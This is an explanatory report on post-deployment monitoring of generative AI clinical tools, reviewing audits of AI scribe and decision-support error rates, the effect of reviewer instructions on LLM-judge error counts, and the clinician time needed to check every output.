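# Automated monitoring of generative AI clinical tools after deployment

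## What are these tools, and what does monitoring them after deployment mean?

Generative AI clinical tools are software that produces text for use in patient care, such as consultation notes, replies to patients' messages and suggested diagnoses. They run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to generate new text. The usual safeguard is sign-off, in which a clinician reviews and approves the AI's draft before it enters the medical record or goes to the patient. Post-deployment monitoring means any continuing check on a tool's outputs and effects once clinicians use it with real patients. In automated monitoring, software does part of that checking, and may include a second AI model.

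### From conversation to record

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to sign. Hospitals buy scribes mainly to reduce the time clinicians spend writing notes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study by two Emory University researchers, cites an estimate of nearly two hours of documentation for every hour of direct clinical time.

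In a hypothetical visit, a 58-year-old woman sees her family doctor about dizziness, and the doctor records their conversation on a phone. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. The scribe then assembles a prompt, which is all the text the language model receives. The prompt contains the transcript, the maker's standing instructions on headings and style, and, in some products, details from the patient's chart. The model generates a draft note from the prompt. A mistake at one step passes to the next. For example, if the transcript has the wrong drug name, a model that receives only the transcript can't check it against the recording.

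The draft appears in the electronic health record, the software a hospital or clinic uses for patient files, and the doctor edits it. The draft might list a blood pressure tablet as current when the patient said she had stopped taking it. The doctor may correct the mistake or miss it before signing.

A cardiologist may rely on the note a month after sign-off, and billing staff translate it into the codes that determine payment. Some later uses are automated. *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Abridge, one of the larger scribe makers, launched a product in September 2026 that checks inpatient claims against the bedside conversation before the hospital sends the bill. An error about the blood pressure tablet can therefore reach people who never met the patient and have no reason to doubt the record.

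### Questions, answers and replies

A decision-support tool offers a clinician a diagnosis, a treatment suggestion or an answer about a patient. The best-known American example is OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence* (Paragi, 2026), an assessment written for hospitals in Louisiana, describes it as the most widely adopted platform of its kind among US physicians. Typically a doctor types in the patient's profile and other conditions and asks what to do, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which summarises reporting by NBC News. The software retrieves relevant medical literature, and the model writes an answer with citations. The doctor reads the answer and decides what to do. Often there is no draft to sign, so the patient's record may not show that the tool influenced care.

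A careful reader can check a scribe's note against its transcript, but a treatment suggestion has to be checked against the literature, which is larger and open to interpretation. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, found that OpenEvidence avoided made-up citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. Confirming that a reference exists will not catch these misinterpretations.

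AI-drafted replies to patients sit between the two. A patient might ask through the hospital's online portal whether she can take ibuprofen with her other medicines. The software puts her message into a prompt, usually with some of her chart, and the model drafts an answer. A nurse or doctor then edits, discards or sends the draft. A good reply has to be both faithful to the chart and medically sound, and the patient may act on it the same evening.

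These categories are merging. A single scribe product can write the note, prepare the bill and propose a diagnosis or treatment, so Angus, Khera and colleagues class scribes as "hybrid tools" in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the October 2025 report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA. Pennic (2026) reports in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* that the scribe company Abridge extended a decision-support agent connected to patients' charts across more than 300 health systems in August 2026. A hospital that bought a scribe may now have a decision-support tool as well, and a monitoring plan written for notes will not cover the tool's advice.

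### How widely clinicians use them

The figures here are American, and they count different things. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February 2026, physicians reported which AI uses they had already built into their practice. The answers below come from 1,342 respondents in 2026 and 1,183 in 2024.

| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
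|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Altogether, 72% had adopted at least one use. The report's more prominent figure of 81% also includes physicians who were only aware of AI in their practice. The row for visit notes is the closest match for scribes, though it covers more than scribes. Doximity, an online network for physicians, asked about voice-based documentation tools such as ambient scribes in a survey and got almost the same figure, 29% in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April.

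Adoption appears much higher when measured by hospital. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals* covered the 2,784 hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records. In June 2025, 1,744 of them (62.6%) belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. That is about 27% of all US hospitals, without counting any adopters that use other record software. The method counts every hospital in such a system as an adopter, so a pilot in a few clinics can count as adoption across the whole system. The surveys are a better guide to how many clinicians actually use a scribe.

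The market is also concentrated. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of the installations in the Epic study, so a fault in one of them could affect many hospitals at once. Microsoft Dragon Copilot has since replaced DAX Copilot, according to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026). More large deployments are coming. In *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, Pennic (2026) reported in September that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had selected Abridge under a contract for ambient AI in a health system for more than nine million veterans.

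Usage logs are available for decision support tools, and they are better evidence than a survey. A study published in JAMA on October 15, 2026 followed about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinicians submitted 270 million queries in that time. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of the queries and diagnosis for 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, which matters for sign-off because they are less able to notice a wrong answer there.

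### Why similar inputs can give different outputs

A language model does not look up a stored answer. At each step it gives every possible next word (strictly, every next word or fragment of one) a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of word i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a patient mumbled how often she takes a tablet, and the model scores "once" at 2 and "twice" at 1, with everything else negligible. At a temperature of 1, "once" has a probability of 73% and "twice" 27%, so about one draft in four would give the wrong frequency if she takes it once a day. At 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%. Near zero the model picks "once" practically every time, which makes the drafts consistent without making them any more likely to be right.

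Each chosen word then becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can grow into a different sentence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed the effect of differences in the prompt in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for its advisory committee. Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which makers build clinical tools, have billions of internal parameters, and a slight change in the wording of a prompt can alter the response.

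Open-ended input makes exhaustive testing impossible. A conventional risk calculator with ten yes-or-no boxes has 1,024 possible inputs, and a tester could run them all in an afternoon. A patient's message of just 20 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, has 10⁶⁰ possible forms. Most of those are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any test set, and a recorded consultation is much longer. The FDA's paper calls it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" before release.

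Makers of clinical tools also often rely on a foundation model that belongs to another company. They may not know what data the model was trained on, and they may have little control over when it changes. For these reasons, the FDA suggested that monitoring after sale might need to complement review before sale. The FDA's paper raised questions for debate and did not set policy.

### The vocabulary of errors and checks

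A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is content in an output that the consultation or record does not support. The FDA gives the example of a scribe that should summarise a visit but adds a diagnosis that nobody raised. An omission is a fact that the consultation or record established but the output leaves out. For example, a patient says that penicillin gives her a rash, but the note does not mention the allergy. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to remember what should be there.

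Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time, caused by new patients, new uses or changes to the software. A scribe that recorded medication doses well in March may start omitting them in June, after its maker switches to a new model. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that drift works differently in language models than in older medical AI. A conventional program for predicting sepsis is trained on one set of patients, and its accuracy declines predictably as new patients differ more from that set. A language model is not trained on a defined patient population for one task, so nobody can assume the same steady decline. Its performance may shift because of a reworded prompt, outdated medical knowledge or a new setting, and a hospital may not know when a vendor has updated the model. OpenEvidence changes continuously,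 and the systematic review of its early studies gives this as one reason to be cautious about any test made at a single point in time.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to report errors in another model's output, usually by comparing it with its source. A judge given the transcript and draft from the dizziness visit might flag "continues all medications" because the patient said she had stopped one. Kellogg and colleagues favour using such judges for frequent, cheap screening and having people review the flagged cases, but they add that the judges themselves need validation and continuing oversight.

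Two numbers describe how well a check works, whether a person or a program performs it. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. If 100 of 1,000 notes contain an error, a check that flags 80 of those and 90 of the 900 sound notes has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Even at those rates, more than half of its 170 flags are false, so a clinician who works through them will spend most of her effort on notes with nothing wrong.

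### Four activities that go by the name of checking

People who say that a clinical AI tool "has been checked" may mean any of four things.

| Activity | Who does it | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The maker, sometimes also the hospital | Before the tool affects care | A chosen set of cases |
| Review by the user | The clinician who receives the output | Before sign-off or before acting on an answer | One output at a time |
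| Monitoring in bulk | The hospital, the maker or a contractor | Throughout use | Many outputs together |
| Post-market surveillance | The maker, as the regulator requires | After a medical device goes on sale | Reports of harm and any performance data the regulator demands |

The scribe that starts leaving out doses in June shows how monitoring differs from testing before release and from a doctor's review of her own notes. The scribe would have passed the tests before release, because they ran on the earlier model. A doctor might restore a missing dose on Tuesday and another on Friday without suspecting a wider problem, since every draft needs some editing. Someone who tracks the whole hospital's notes could see the share with missing doses rise from, say, 1% to 4% within a week or two of the update.

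Kellogg and colleagues describe another, subtler hypothetical case. A hospital uses one language model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Each task produces only a few missing facts, too few to show a pattern. Pooling them reveals a pattern caused by inputs above a certain length. No single reader could have found it, because the evidence was spread across three sets of documents that different people sign.

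Bulk monitoring can find an error too late to prevent harm. If a hospital scores its notes overnight, a wrong dose may have gone to the pharmacy before the error is flagged. Users review the output before it can cause harm, so their review is still useful in a hospital that adopts bulk monitoring.

Post-market surveillance differs from the rest because a regulator can legally require it. The maker must then collect the information and report it, whereas a hospital can start or stop its own monitoring as it likes. In the United States the duty applies to medical devices, and Angus and colleagues point out that many healthcare AI tools fall outside the FDA's oversight. Any monitoring of those tools after release depends on what the hospital and the maker choose to do or agree to in their contract.

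## What do AI scribes and decision-support tools get wrong, and how often?

In *One note in three* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. They also found that a different standard of review could have put the figure anywhere from 28% to 97%. Other published error rates for these tools also depend on the review standard, but few research teams have measured by how much.

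### A census of three scribes

Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors playing the patients. Another 45 were American outpatient visits from a research dataset. The researchers wrote the remaining 40, including 30 with planted details of the kind scribes tend to mishandle. Two products were given replayed audio. The third was given transcripts and generated two notes per consultation, in different formats. The three products generated 565 notes in total.

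The study used language models to find the errors. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for one type of error on each of the first 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine further. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked those candidates against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if they could justify doing so at all. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 candidates in 177 notes. Because different passes could find the same error, the study estimates that these represent about 265 distinct errors.

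These were the six largest groups:

| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | The patient takes ibuprofen for cramps, and the note lists nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A man who gives his name as John Smith becomes "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the note has the advice but no diagnosis |
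| Vague timing turned into a date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
| Examination that never took place | 42 | 10 | A telephone consultation comes back with examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that the patient still has to book appears as performed that day |

Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point and could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The software had turned the patient's history into a clinical finding, which a specialist reading the note is likely to trust more than the history itself. The researchers could not say how often this happens because they did not know how many of the other consultations took place remotely.

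In many of the failures, the scribe filled a gap in the recording with a specific detail. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. One type of error fitted no category in the published schemes. A clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed to a wrist brace, and two products recorded the thumb splint as treatment given.

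The test did not involve live care, and the products had no patient record. A scribe connected to a hospital's record system would normally know the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes still contained a failure. The share ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products, but the products received the consultations in different ways, so the authors did not rank them.

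Clinicians checked only a small sample. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also accepted as genuine all 13 candidate errors that the models had rejected and the authors had mixed in. The models may have rejected real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error they are shown. The samples are too small to tell which. The authors are from Composo, a company that made none of the three products, and they have released their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the count.

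### How the reviewer's instruction changes the count

To test how much their method affected the results, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review about a fifth of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors, changing only the instruction. Under the strict version, the model was to reject any candidate error it defensibly could. The lenient version had it keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before sign-off, even if the point was minor or arguable.

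| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review kept all 134 errors that the strict panel kept in this sample and added 889 more. Neither rate is presented as the true one. The strict rate is closer to the share of notes with an error that nobody could reasonably dispute, and the lenient rate is closer to the share that a careful doctor would want to edit. Adding a second model to the strict review barely changed the total, but replacing one model with the other doubled the share of notes flagged.

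Fox and colleagues cite a scribe maker's study that found the same effect in the maker's own data. The share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. Clinicians' judgments are not a firm standard either. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

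A hospital that uses a language model to audit its AI scribe has to keep both the auditing model and its instructions fixed. If the hospital changes either one, a later jump in recorded errors may come from that change and not from the scribe.

A strict instruction also changes which types of error the panel confirms. The panel verified 24.6% of the candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A reviewer can check a fabrication by searching the transcript, but must judge what belongs in the note to confirm an omission. The panel also rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, under a heading where a reader might not look for it. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the census's findings, a low share that probably reflects the method more than the scribes.

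### What the other audits found

Auditors who relied on human reviewers found mostly omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues adapted 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which medical residents and researchers read aloud to two scribe products. The residents then checked the drafts for errors. The team sorted the errors into four classes, which Fox and colleagues later reused: omissions, additions, wrong outputs (such as linking a fact to the wrong test) and irrelevant or misplaced text.

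*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial scribes and a free one on 14 simulated visits, grading the notes against a checklist of key facts for each visit. The free scribe misstated or omitted 46.1% of the facts, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the commercial ones. The commercial scribes' transcripts averaged 13.9 errors each, and about a fifth of those errors reached the notes. Many of the medication errors seemed to start when speech recognition got a drug's name wrong.

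AI scribes can also repeat other people's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which interpreters made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and another carried 12. A check that compares the notes with what the interpreters said would miss all the errors they carried over.

The largest sentence-by-sentence study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), comes from the scribe maker Tortus. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes, which a language model had written from 25 consultations under each of 18 set-ups with different prompts and workflows. One set-up, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 25 major fabrications, compared with 4 from a simpler set-up on the same number of consultations.

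*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI-drafted notes from visits with real patients. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians who had volunteered to try a scribe rated 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. They reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included, and how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

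| Audit | Notes | Reviewers | Overall result | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44, from scripted visits | Residents who had read the scripts | Error in 70% of notes | 83% and 54% of each product's errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70, from simulated visits | Graders with a checklist | 26.3% of key facts wrong or missing | 76.3% of errors |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, from consultations with actors | Two doctors for each sentence | Fabrication in 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
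| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | The treating physician | Concern about 32% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, from replayed or written consultations | AI models under strict instructions | Failure in 31.3% of notes | 23.1% of findings, 15.4% of notes |

These percentages have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues' rates look much lower than the rest because they are per sentence, and transcripts in their study averaged 110 sentences and notes 29. Their rates work out to about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 fabrications per note. The only two audits that counted omissions in the same unit found them in 18% and 15.4% of notes, but their methods were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence.

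Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the audits that used human reviewers and reported this share. The 86% comes from a study by Kernberg and colleagues, cited in the census, which tested ChatGPT-4 on transcripts rather than a commercial scribe. Fox and colleagues show that changing the reviewer alone can move the share by 11.6 percentage points, so it is unclear how much of the 32-point range reflects real differences between products. Biro and colleagues found a 29-point difference between two products under the same reviewers, which suggests that product differences explain some of the range.

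Fabrications are rarer than omissions, but each one is more likely to be serious. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors judged that 44% of fabricated sentences could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, against 16.7% of omissions. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians gave one of the top two severity ratings to 9 of 41 notes with fabrications and 7 of 64 with omissions. Omissions can still do more damage in total because they are more common. Asgari and colleagues counted 286 omissions that could change diagnosis or treatment, and 84 such fabrications.

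The worst error in these audits involved a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor said the patient would be admitted immediately and given an intravenous antibiotic. The free product recorded the plan as considering admission and starting antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. Anderson and colleagues judged that this error could have killed the patient.

### How AI notes compare with notes written by people

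Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so an AI scribe's error rate should be compared with the human rate. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that the average human note has at least one error and four omissions. Their AI notes had no more of either, but the estimate comes from other researchers, who may have counted differently.

*AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (UW Medicine, 2026) describes a direct comparison by Veterans Health Administration researchers. Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from software, scored the notes on a 50-point quality scale. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. In a case of acute back pain, they averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes averaged 20.3, according to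 Federal Practitioner. The gaps were especially wide when there was background noise or the speakers wore masks. The clinicians worked from recordings rather than in a busy clinic, which may have raised their scores.

Notes can also score well and still contain errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six primary care products, rated every product's notes good or excellent but found omissions in all six. Evaluators in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, the scribe maker Suki's study of 97 visits, reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, yet preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%. Fox and colleagues point out that a standard by which a fifth of physicians' notes contain hallucinations must be loose.

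*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared errors in physician-written and AI-generated hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. The physicians' records averaged 1.38 errors, GPT-5.1's 2.31 and DeepSeek's 2.56. Most of the difference came from omissions, which were more than twice as common in the AI records. Fabrication rates did not differ significantly. These were ward-round records, not notes from recorded conversations, so the results may not apply to scribes.

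On this evidence, AI drafts leave out more than clinicians do, and it is unclear whether they invent more. But a hospital would want to compare the note a doctor signs after editing an AI draft with the note the same doctor would have written alone. Taylor Anderson, who led the five-product audit, told Federal Practitioner that no current research covers the edited note. How the two notes compare depends on how many errors clinicians catch, which is studied separately.

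### Errors in diagnostic and treatment advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) rates individual actions instead of whole answers, because a clinical case may have several acceptable answers. It uses 100 real cases in which a generalist doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in those cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on their balance of benefit and harm. An AI system loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one.

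Researchers tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so advice may be dangerous even if a doctor checks each recommendation and finds nothing wrong. All the systems did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the answer.

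*IatroBench* (2026), a test of six models with a preregistered analysis plan, found a similar result. Every model's average harm score was higher for omissions than for harmful statements. However, a version of Claude Opus did the scoring, and Claude Opus was also one of the models tested.

The best evidence from real clinics comes from Kenya. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians asked GPT-4o for advice through the record system.

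| Physicians' finding | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful AI recommendation, major concern | 37 | 2.5% |
| Harmful AI recommendation, minor concern | 78 | 5.3% |
| Fabricated or inaccurate content in the AI's response | 50 | 3.4% |
| Safety concern in the clinician's own first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Severe or life-threatening risk in those first notes | 137 | 9% |

The most common harmful recommendation was an inappropriate drug. At least 65 of the 115 harmful responses contained no fabrication, so a check for made-up facts alone would have missed more than half of them. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 67 visits. In 118 visits, the AI's advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's first notes. The model is now old, and newer ones may do better.

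Clinicians' own error rate matters here because without the tool they would have made the decision alone. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports scores for limiting the extent of possible harm on written test cases, also from Kenya, with higher scores being safer. Clinicians averaged 3.16, and every AI model scored above 4.25. In a randomised US study of 101 generalist physicians, Wu and colleagues found that the physicians made better plans with AI help than without it but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

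The evidence on AI answers to patients is older. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of AI replies to patients' messages in which 7.1% carried a risk of severe harm and 0.6% a risk of death. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports that another group tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 222 patient questions and found unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of them, depending on the model.

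### Why an error count does not measure patient harm

An error injures a patient only if it gets past review, someone acts on it and the action does damage. Roughly,

patients harmed = errors × share that reviewers miss × share that someone acts on × share of those actions that cause injury

The audits measured errors in draft notes but did not track what happened to those errors afterward, so they can't show how many patients were injured. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors, which is close to the rate that Taylor and colleagues found. Suppose also, using rates invented for this example, that doctors miss half of the errors, later readers act on a fifth of the missed errors, and one in ten of those actions injures a patient. That would be 0.5 injured patients per 1,000 notes, or 500 a year in a health system that produces a million notes annually.

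A total error count also gives trivial and dangerous errors the same weight. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) makes this point about advice. A fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol each add one to the hallucination count, but a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

Severity ratings help, but they are judgments about potential harm, and they vary as much as the error counts do. Anderson and colleagues found an average of three errors per note with the potential for moderate to severe harm. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians saw a risk of serious harm in about one in 19 notes. Part of the gap comes from differences in the products and in the threshold for harm. The physicians also judged their own patients' notes from memory, without a checklist.

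Few researchers have looked for injuries to patients. A review of 30 studies of AI medical summaries, cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, found only one that analysed the risks to patients. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial of two scribes, received one report of a mild adverse event, and doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". This is somewhat reassuring, but an allergy missing from a note may harm the patient months later in another clinic, where nobody would think to connect the harm to the scribe.

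Better treatment plans do not guarantee better patient outcomes. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites a primary care trial that randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without AI advice. The advice improved treatment plans, but the trial found no statistically significant fall in treatment failures within 14 days.

Agweyu and colleagues followed up the harmful recommendations in the Kenyan clinics and found no resulting injuries, but their sample of 1,469 visits was too small to rule out rare ones. When an event never occurs in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or 1 in 490 for this sample. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations over those three months, so up to about 75 patients could have been harmed at that rate.

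## How much clinician time would checking every output take?

Reading the full transcript behind every AI-drafted note would take a busy doctor about four hours a day. In studies that measured time savings, AI scribes saved users less than half an hour a day. Rereading just the note takes only minutes, but many of the errors that the audits found can't be detected that way.

### Reading every transcript

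Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day for 20 minutes each. Assume that doctor and patient together speak 150 words a minute, with no long silences. For reading speed, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, used 238 words a minute, a typical adult rate, to model how long doctors at a Melbourne hospital needed to review AI drafts. On those figures:

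- 20 minutes × 150 words a minute = 3,000 words in each transcript
- 3,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute = 12.6 minutes to read it
- 12.6 minutes × 20 patients = 252 minutes, or 4.2 hours a day

Reading takes 63% as long as the conversation (150 ÷ 238), whatever the length of the visit. Shorter visits therefore don't reduce a doctor's total reading time for the day if the doctor fills the time saved with more visits.

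If half of each visit passes in silence, for instance during an examination, the total drops to 2.1 hours. But 238 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary text once, and a checker has to remember the note and reread passages that seem to conflict with it. *Artificial Authority*, a review of research on LLM judges, describes a study in which physicians took around 10 minutes to evaluate each AI summary of a patient's records. At that pace, 20 summaries would take 3.3 hours, although the task was different because the physicians were scoring nine qualities.

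Even a full reading would miss mistakes in the transcript itself. To catch a drug name that the speech recognition got wrong, the doctor would have to replay the recording. Replaying all 20 visits at normal speed would take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

Answers from decision-support tools could take even longer to check, because their source is the medical literature. If an answer cites three papers of 4,000 words each, reading them takes 50 minutes.

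### Rereading only the note

The drafts in the Melbourne study had a median length of 168 words. A doctor can read a draft of that length in 42 seconds and 20 of them in 14 minutes. Reading the transcripts would take about 18 times as long.

A quick reread can catch a note that contradicts itself or gets the patient's sex wrong, but it is much less likely to catch errors that read naturally. For example, the note may record a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still has to book it, or include a splint that the clinician suggested and then withdrew. To catch these errors, the doctor has to remember what happened. Omissions are even harder to notice because there is no sentence to question.

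### How much time scribes save

The randomised trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), assigned physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. It found that time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group, and did not change significantly with DAX Copilot. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group's average also fell, by 18 seconds, so the scribe itself saved 23 seconds a note.

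This average includes many visits without a scribe, since physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If all the time saved came from the visits with Nabla, the saving would be about 78 seconds per scribed note. A doctor could read 309 words in that time, roughly a tenth of a 3,000-word transcript.

A second randomised trial found a larger effect. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) studied 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin's health system. With an AI scribe, they spent about 20 fewer minutes (0.34 hours) a day on notes. This figure excludes a few extreme values.

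The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), is observational and compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic institutions. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours (27.3 fewer for those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits), but their total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work, including reviewing documentation for accuracy.

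Smaller studies fall in the same range. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a proof-of-concept study in orthopaedics, physicians took 55 seconds to edit an AI note and 81 seconds to write one themselves. The Melbourne researchers used word counts to model a saving of 7.1 hours over 248 notes, or 103 seconds each. At least one of them was affiliated with the scribe's maker.

The last column of the table shows how many transcripts a doctor could read in the time saved, at 12.6 minutes per transcript. A doctor with 20 patients would need that number to reach 20 to read every patient's transcript within the time saved.

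| Study | Design | Documentation time saved | Transcripts a day that the saving would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | Randomised | 23 seconds a note (7.7 minutes for 20) | 0.6 |
| Afshar and Baumann | Randomised | 20 minutes a day | 1.6 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, all adopters | Observational | 16.0 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 1.3 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, frequent users | Observational | 27.3 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 2.2 |
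| *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* | Proof of concept | 26 seconds a note (8.7 minutes for 20) | 0.7 |
| Akhlaghi and colleagues | Modelled from word counts | 103 seconds a note (34 minutes for 20) | 2.7 |

Checking every draft in full would take more time than the AI scribe saves. The adopters in Rotenstein and colleagues' study spent about 2.7 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours before they had a scribe. Reading 20 transcripts takes 4.2 hours, so a doctor who had to read the transcript for every draft would finish sooner by writing the notes herself.

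Even with the most favourable result, checking every output would take more time than the AI scribe saves. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, found that documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%, which saved about a quarter of the encounter. If the rest of the encounter was conversation, reading the transcript would take about 40% of the encounter's length.

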